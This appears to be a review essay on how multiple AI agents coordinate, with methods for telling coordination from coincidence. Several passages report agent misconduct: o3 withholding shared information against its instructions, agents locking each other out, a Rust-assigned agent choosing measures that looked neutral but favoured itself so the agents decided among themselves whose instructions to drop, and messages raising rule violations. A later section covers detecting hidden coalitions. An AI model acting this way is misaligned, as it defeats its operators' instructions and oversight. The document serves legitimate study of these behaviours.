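In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) varied what two coding agents could see of each other. In some tasks, the natural solutions clash. For example, one feature might sort a list without regard to capital letters, while another might add an option to reverse the order. If each agent rewrites the same line for its own feature, someone still has to write a version that does both. In other tasks, the agents' code must fit together, as when one agent writes a function that the other's code uses.

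The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both developers, with the cost in tokens relative to a single agent:

| Arrangement | Clashing tasks | Tasks that must fit together | Cost on clashing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both tasks | 62% | 86% | 1.00 |
| Second agent starts from the first one's finished code | 54% | 77% | 1.18 |
| Two at once, neither aware of the other | 16% | 57% | 1.17 |
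| Two at once, each aware of the other | 26% | 60% | 1.14 |
| Two at once, with messages | 20% | 63% | 1.42 |
| Two at once, with messages and the other's task | 56% | 83% | 2.74 |

Knowing that a partner existed made no significant difference. Messages helped only a little, and the best of four messaging designs reached just 32% on clashing tasks. Some agents read messages too late. Others agreed on a good design, but each left the merging to the other.

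When each agent could read the other's task, the pair succeeded almost as often as the single agent. Both agents were also prompted to solve the two tasks together, so some of the improvement may have come from each agent doing both tasks. That would also help explain the high cost.

Seeing the first agent's finished code helped the second agent a lot, but also seeing the history of who had changed what did not help. With the history, the second agent overwrote its partner's work in 30% of hand-offs, up from 15% without it. The history didn't include the reasons for the edits, and agents often compared them with their own task and replaced them as failed attempts at it. Without the history, agents sometimes treated the same code as part of the original program and extended it.

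Six combinations of open-weight models and agent software gave similar results. On clashing tasks, they averaged 60% with a single agent, 19% with two agents unaware of each other, and 60% after a hand-off. But hand-offs become impractical with many agents, since each has to wait for the others.

Cho and Lee instead let agents edit the same files at the same time. In their main comparison, pairs running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 built a financial ledger, and the same model rated the results from 0 to 1. Pairs that worked in separate copies scored 0.456, while a single agent with only about half as much compute scored 0.544. Sharing files raised the pairs' score to 0.575, and letting them also claim files, post messages and see each other's status raised it to 0.669. The difference between 0.456 and 0.669 is statistically significant, but there were too few runs to be sure of the intermediate differences.

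### Agreeing on what a signal means

Agents can fail at joint work even when neither has a reason to withhold information. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) gave two agents the same six-by-six maze, with about half the squares hidden on each agent's map. Together the maps showed the whole maze, and the agents had to agree on every move. Nearly all of the 32 models did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when working alone with both maps, so combining the information was not the only difficulty.

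In one failed conversation between two Grok 3 agents, one gave the row before the column and the other read the column first. Neither noticed the mistake at once because the start, (1, 1), and the goal, (5, 5), are the same in either order. Small models trained to imitate larger ones tended to lose the most performance when working together. Much of the gap closed when a stronger model wrote the opening messages before a weaker one took over.

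Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested whether models recognise that they have no shared code. In their game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. They share a score of 10 for a right guess and −10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. Removing the wall guarantees a score of 5. If p is the chance that Bob reads the light as Alice intended, the expected score from signalling is 20p − 10. This exceeds 5 only if p is above three quarters, and with a stranger p is about one half.

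Gemini 3 Pro always switched the light on for a cat, which worked well with copies of itself, but GPT-5.2 took the light to mean a dog. In their reasoning, both described their choice as the natural or usual one. When the prompt described GPT-5.2's partner as a copy, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in only about 5% of games, down from about 75%. It switched the light on regardless of the animal instead of using it as a code, so the light gave Bob no information.

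Being copies of each other does help agents in some games. *For Your Eyes Only* (2026) and *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) both tested copies that had no chance to agree on a plan. The first suggests that when such copies coordinate, they probably rely on tendencies they share from training. In the second, copies did well in many two-player games, especially when they had to choose the same action, but were far less reliable in larger teams.

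Copies can also cause trouble when they need to act differently. Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents flooded the system with requests, and in one run it accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests.

Newer models have mixed results in the cat-and-dog game. More reasoning led Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2. Models do much better when they can write a program and test it first. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) gave models up to two hours to write programs for harder games, then paired those programs with unfamiliar ones. In one kitchen of a cooking game, neural networks trained with their own partners scored 195 with those partners but only 40 with networks from other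 training runs. The corresponding scores for GPT-6 Astra's programs were 213 and 211.

Programs by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 also worked well together. Some programs signalled which convention they would use, checked whether their partner followed it, and switched if it did not. These results contradict the finding by Hayler and colleagues that programs written by language models coordinate poorly with strangers. Better models are only part of the reason. The older models had to write their programs in one attempt, and repeated testing was essential for consistently good results.

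### Seeing everything and still holding back

The agents in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* could see almost everything they needed. Ten agents worked on tasks that each required four pieces of information, and a public directory listed who held each piece. Agents lost nothing by sharing a piece, and every agent was told to maximise the group's total revenue. Yet groups running on o3 completed only 17% as many tasks as a simple program that always cooperated. Groups on the weaker o3-mini reached 50%, and those on Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79%.

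The researchers then automated half of each exchange. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95%, so it could do the work. When software made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, it reached 15%. o3 was withholding information, which fits the bargaining language in its private reasoning. Paying agents a small bonus for each piece they shared nearly tripled the number of tasks o3 completed.

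Hiding the other agents' revenues increased output by 49% for GPT-5 mini and 22% for o3, but reduced it by 15% for Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suggest that comparing revenues made some models competitive, while others used the comparison to follow the group's progress. The change also hid public system messages and each agent's own earlier thoughts, so hiding the revenues may not explain the whole effect.

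### When agents discover that their goals conflict

Anthropic asked three agents to translate one program into different languages. The agents could see the damage they did to each other, but not the instructions that led to it. Each run lasted four hours. Anthropic counted a run as settled by force if an agent locked the others out, by withdrawal if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed to a solution. Anthropic's pricing agents had less to work out, since they all wanted higher profits.

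Nearly all Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce, but agents on Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview often locked the others out before restoring their access and negotiating. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models reached a settlement within two hours, while dozens of runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 remained unresolved. Agents reached a truce when they realised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not simply hostile. They then cleaned up the damage and often asked for a human to step in.

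In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best. The agent assigned to Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. It won, and the other two agents gave up the translations they had been asked to make. The contest ended the fighting, but the agents had decided among themselves whose instructions to abandon.

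## How can coordination be told apart from coincidence?

Copies of one model can make matching choices without coordinating. The 18 of 30 agents that chose the branch name "mvp-game-loop" probably did this. In another Anthropic experiment, agents wrote short stories on any subject they liked, and several called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". This happened in more than one run, and agents in separate runs presumably could not see each other's titles.

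Suppose a copy working alone picks "mvp-game-loop" 60% of the time. Without coordinating, 18 out of 30 copies would then pick it on average, and two copies would both pick it 36% of the time. To show that agents had coordinated on the name, researchers would first need to know how often isolated copies choose it.

In other cases, coordination is harder to tell apart from coincidence. When Anthropic's agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and could send messages, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which lowered their payoffs. They may have reacted to each other or reasoned identically from the same situation.

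Two agents can behave alike because they share a cause, such as a model or a prompt, because one copies the other, or because each adjusts to the other. Changing one agent's behaviour can help distinguish these explanations. If A and B share only a cause, forcing A to act differently leaves B unchanged. If B copies A, changing A affects B, but changing B doesn't affect A. If they adjust to each other, changing either one affects the other. The arithmetic experiment included a test of this kind, giving the agents private stores to remove the link between them while keeping everything else the same.

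### Signals that nobody uses

A message can carry information even if nobody acts on it. Suppose two delivery robots read a sign showing whether the north or the south gate is open, and both go to the open gate. Robot 1 sends "1" before it goes north and "2" before it goes south, but robot 2 ignores the messages. The messages would always predict where robot 2 goes, so an observer might conclude that robot 2 obeys them. Swapping the messages at random would show that it doesn't, because robot 2 would still go to the open gate.

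Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish positive signalling from positive listening. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, and positive listening if messages it receives change what it does. Most of the measures they found in earlier work on invented signals tested only for positive signalling.

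One such measure uses mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

The sum covers every combination of values, and the result is in bits. A fair coin toss contains 1 bit. If each gate is open half the time, the message and robot 2's move share 1 bit, which is the maximum for two options.

Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on games with new random payoffs in every round. Both players saw all the payoffs, exchanged messages and then acted simultaneously. When there were two actions to choose from, the mutual information between a player's message and its own next action was 0.202 out of a possible 0.693 (using natural logarithms), compared with about 0.001 for random messages. The players seemed to have learned to announce their moves.

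The researchers then repeated the training but replaced every message with a random one before it arrived. The original messages could no longer influence anybody, yet they still scored 0.198. The players' "announcements" were a by-product of using the same internal layers to produce both the action and the message. Anything that separated the actions therefore tended to separate the messages too. The score was 0.171 even when the part that chose the message received no training. With separate networks for actions and messages, it fell to 0.028.

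Lowe and colleagues tested whether trained players listened to each other by substituting every possible message while keeping the rest of the game fixed. The substitution had almost no effect on the other player's choice in 89% of games with two actions and 99.9% of games with eight. The players had little reason to listen, because the payoffs already revealed about as much about the opponent's next move as the message did.

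Training one set of agents with the communication channel and another without it is a more reliable test than switching off the channel after training. A network may perform badly when the channel is switched off because it has never encountered a blank message, even if the real messages contained nothing useful.

Passive measures can also miss real listening. Suppose player 1 always announces its move truthfully and player 2 always chooses the best reply. Depending on the payoffs, the best reply to action 1 may be action 1 or action 2. Over many random games, the message alone therefore gives no information about player 2's move, even though player 2 uses it every time.

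### Information that exists only in combination

The exclusive-or rule is the simplest case of this. It takes two inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match:

| First input | Second input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If you know only that the first input is 0, the result is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each combination of first input and result has probability ¼, which equals ½ × ½, so every logarithm in the formula is zero and the mutual information is 0 bits. The same is true of the second input. Knowing both inputs tells you the result. Each row has probability ¼, and the ratio inside the logarithm is ¼ / (¼ × ½) = 2, so the four rows add up to 1 bit of mutual information.

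Information that sources provide only together is synergy. Information that each source provides by itself is redundancy, as when two witnesses report the same thing. A method called partial information decomposition divides what two sources reveal about a target Y into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

Mutual information alone does not determine the four parts, so researchers also need a definition of redundancy. One common choice is the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y). Synergy is then the pair's mutual information with Y minus the larger of those two values, which is 1 − 0 = 1 bit for exclusive-or.

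Synergy can occur without coordination. Two fair coins tossed in separate rooms have 1 bit of synergy about whether they match, although neither affects the other. Coordination can also produce redundancy instead of synergy. If two agents watch each other and settle on one file format, either agent's choice reveals the format, so the other's choice adds no information. Synergy is better evidence of coordination when it concerns what the agents will do next.

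### Ten agents and one shared clue

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applies this idea to a game with almost no mutual observability. Ten agents each guess a number from 0 to 50, and their guesses must add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. No agent sees another's guess or knows how many others there are.

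Riedl gives the example of ten agents whose guesses must add up to 55. If all guess 5, the total is 50, and if all guess 6, it is 60. Copies that respond identically will alternate between 5 and 6 forever. They can succeed if five guess 5 and the other five guess 6, but they can't agree on who guesses which because each agent can influence the others only through the total.

Riedl tested three prompts on groups of GPT-4.1 agents, with 200 groups for each prompt. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The second added a persona for each agent, such as a quantum computing engineer who loves classical music. The third kept the personas and added an instruction to consider what others might guess and adjust guesses "to complement the group".

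For agent k in round t, let X be its guess minus an equal share of the target, and let V be the group's total error. Riedl split both into high and low values and calculated four main quantities:

- Pair synergy is the synergy between two agents' current guesses about their next two guesses.
- S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁) compares how well the group's error predicts its next error with the sum of what the individual agents predict.
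- I₃ is the information that three agents' guesses together give about the next group error.
- G₃ is I₃ minus the information from the best pair among those three.

A high I₃ can come from copies of an agent making the same errors at the same time. If ten copies are stuck alternating between guesses of 5 and 6, the group's current error perfectly predicts its next one, which gives 1 bit of information. Each agent's guess gives the same bit, so S is 1 − 10 = −9. I₃ is 1 bit, the maximum, but G₃ is 0 because two agents predict the next error as well as three.

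Riedl used two kinds of shuffling to rule out such explanations. One swaps guesses between agents within each round, which keeps the total but erases any lasting roles. The other cuts the game into short blocks of rounds and rearranges them, which keeps each guess with the agent that made it but disrupts longer patterns. He then subtracted the typical value in the shuffled games from the value in the real game. For the ten stuck copies, rearranging blocks of two rounds leaves the alternation intact, so I₃ is 1 bit in both the real and shuffled games and the corrected value is 0.

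| | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant pair synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| S above its shuffled value | Yes | Yes | Yes, but weaker evidence |
| I₃ above its shuffled value | No | No | Yes |
| G₃ above its shuffled value | Slightly | No | No |

I₃ was clearly above its shuffled value only when agents were asked to think about each other. These agents' guesses carried information about where the group was heading, and pairs of agents carried about as much of it as sets of three. Agents differed from each other more consistently when they had personas, and more consistently still with the third prompt. One agent wrote that "my 8 will help cover the lower part safely" in case others guessed 9 or 10. Which personas a group had did not seem to matter.

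Riedl concludes that the third prompt turned a collection of agents into an integrated group. He assigned the prompts at random, so the third prompt caused the change in the measures. But groups given that prompt were not significantly more successful than the others. Their roles were also not entirely spontaneous, because the prompt instructed agents to complement each other. The specific division of roles did develop without instruction, since nobody told any particular agent to guess high or low.

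Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better. Riedl measured this over only the first ten rounds, because groups that succeed stop playing and have less time to develop any pattern.

Results varied between models. Groups running Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, succeeded at most 14% of the time with any prompt, and most got stuck alternating between guesses that were too high and too low. Groups running Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded 60% of the time with the plain prompt, 75% with personas and 71% with the third prompt. Qwen3 agents often reasoned in circles when the feedback seemed contradictory, for example when 8 had been too low and 9 too high. They could not settle how much the others had changed their guesses until Riedl added an instruction to repeat the last guess if they kept reconsidering.

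### How sure are these measurements?

Small samples can make unrelated things look related. If two coins are tossed twice each, there is a one in four chance that both will change sides between tosses, so that each seems to predict the other perfectly. The estimated mutual information is 1 bit in that case and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.25 bits, though the true value is 0. The error shrinks with more data but grows with the number of possible outcomes. With 20 observations, a standard approximation gives an error of about 0.04 bits for two quantities that can each be high or low, and about 0.32 bits for two agents' current pair of guesses and their next pair.

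This is a serious problem for Riedl's games, many of which lasted fewer than 15 rounds. Using only two categories reduces the bias, and subtracting the shuffled value removes much of the rest, since shuffled games have a similar bias. But only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the test for S at the 5% level, which is no more than chance would produce, so the evidence for S comes entirely from combining hundreds of groups.

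The game itself can also create synergy. Two agents' guesses together affect whether the total is too high, and that feedback affects what both guess next, even if neither considers the other. To account for this, Riedl built a baseline from simulated agents that follow a fixed search rule and ignore everyone else. The choice of correction can reverse the ranking of the prompts. When Riedl sorted guesses into three categories instead of two and corrected for this baseline, only groups with the third prompt still showed pair synergy. When he used three categories but corrected for steady trends over time instead, groups with the other two prompts showed it and groups with the third did not.

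S also depends on which group quantity a researcher chooses to predict. It subtracts redundant information once for every agent that has it, so a negative S does not rule out synergy. For these reasons, the I₃ result is the most convincing of the four, though it did not hold for Qwen3.

### Looking for coalitions in hidden states

Agents might form groups that are hard to see in their behaviour. Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, look for such groups in the agents' activations. They record the activations over many trials and estimate the mutual information between every pair of agents. This gives a graph in which each agent is a point and each line is weighted by the mutual information between the two agents it connects. The method then looks for a way to divide the agents into two groups, cutting as little weight as possible without splitting off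 a lone agent.

Suppose A and B share 0.9 bits, C and D share 0.9 bits, and every other pair shares 0.1. Separating A and B from C and D cuts four lines with a total weight of 0.4. Separating A and C from B and D cuts lines with a total weight of 2.0, so the first division is better.

Checking every division would take too long with many agents, so the method uses an approximation. Let M be the table of weights and D a table with each agent's total weight on its diagonal. The method calculates L = I − D^(−1/2) M D^(−1/2), where I is the identity matrix, and finds the eigenvector of L with the second-smallest eigenvalue. It then splits the agents into two groups by the sign of their entries in this eigenvector. In the example, A and B go into one group and C and D into the other.

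This produces a grouping even if there are no real groups. Berg and colleagues therefore also divide the average mutual information within groups by the average between them. The ratio is 9 in the example, and a ratio near 1 means the grouping is meaningless.

The first test of the method used 12 small networks in three groups of four. Each network earned rewards for choosing the same action as the rest of its group. In four of five runs, the first division kept every group intact, and further divisions found all six pairs within the groups every time. When two networks swapped groups during training, rewards soon returned to their earlier level, but the activations showed the new membership in all five runs.

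The researchers also tested for false positives. They trained 12 networks separately, each to imitate one of three fixed rules, so networks with the same rule agreed 98.4% of the time without ever interacting. Two standard methods that sorted the agents by behaviour identified the three groups as "coalitions". Both scored 1.00 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the three groups and 0 is chance, while the new method scored 0.22. The new method's ratio was 1.01, which correctly indicated no real division.

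The new method avoided the false alarm only because each network received its own random input during the measurement. When all of them received the same input, the false groups came back. The successful tests have a related weakness, because members of a real group received the same target as part of their input. Their activations would have been related even if no member had learned anything about the others, so the method may have detected shared inputs as much as coordination.

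Berg and colleagues also applied the method to a small language model that read about two teams of people. The method recovered the teams from the model's activations at their names. When the stated teams contradicted the description of who worked with whom, the method recovered the stated teams. This shows that the model represents groups it reads about, which is different from several models forming a group. The researchers recommend using the method to flag possible coalitions for a closer look, not to prove collusion.

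### Why interventions are stronger evidence

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, object that researchers call a system "emergent" or "more than the sum of its parts" without saying what would count against the claim. A team may outperform its members because one of them is very good, because several can catch the same error, or because they combine different knowledge. The team's overall score does not distinguish these explanations, which correspond to unique, redundant and synergistic information. Riedl and Rosas argue that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task.

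This makes claims easier to dispute, but researchers still have to decide what counts as a part, what the parts should predict and how far ahead. Theorists also disagree about how to define redundancy, and some of the properties they want are incompatible. The number of terms grows so fast that a full decomposition is impractical with six or more sources. Riedl therefore analyzed his groups of ten in pairs and threes. Riedl and Rosas accept that simpler measures are often useful, and offer the decomposition partly as a way to explain what those measures capture.

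They also caution that synergy in observed data does not establish a cause. To find one, researchers have to change something at random, such as a prompt or a component, and compare the results. This matters more than the choice of information measure for telling coordination from coincidence. In the robot example, the sign and robot 1 always agreed, so no analysis of the recorded messages and moves could show which one robot 2 was following. Researchers could find out by swapping a single message.

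The same approach works for language models. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) tested teams of four agents in which one agent acted after receiving the others' real messages, a placebo in the same format, or nothing. On tasks this agent could complete within the rules without help, real messages raised rule violations by 16.4 percentage points compared with the placebo and 20.3 points compared with no messages. Most of the effect therefore came from the content of the messages, and only about 4 points came from receiving something in that format. The placebo also avoids the problem with switching off a channel, because the agent still receives a normal-looking message. The tasks were artificial and involved a single action, and messages had very different effects when the agent needed information from the others.

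*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) applies similar substitutions to models that exchange activations. It distinguishes four questions: whether the sender's activations contain information, whether the receiver reacts to them, whether their specific content helps with the task, and whether a separate sender adds anything. Team performance alone is not enough to answer these questions, as the earlier test that replaced activations with zeros also suggests.

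Both designs test whether a receiver responds to the sender, but not whether the sender adjusts in return. Testing that would require changing the receiver's behaviour and observing the sender.
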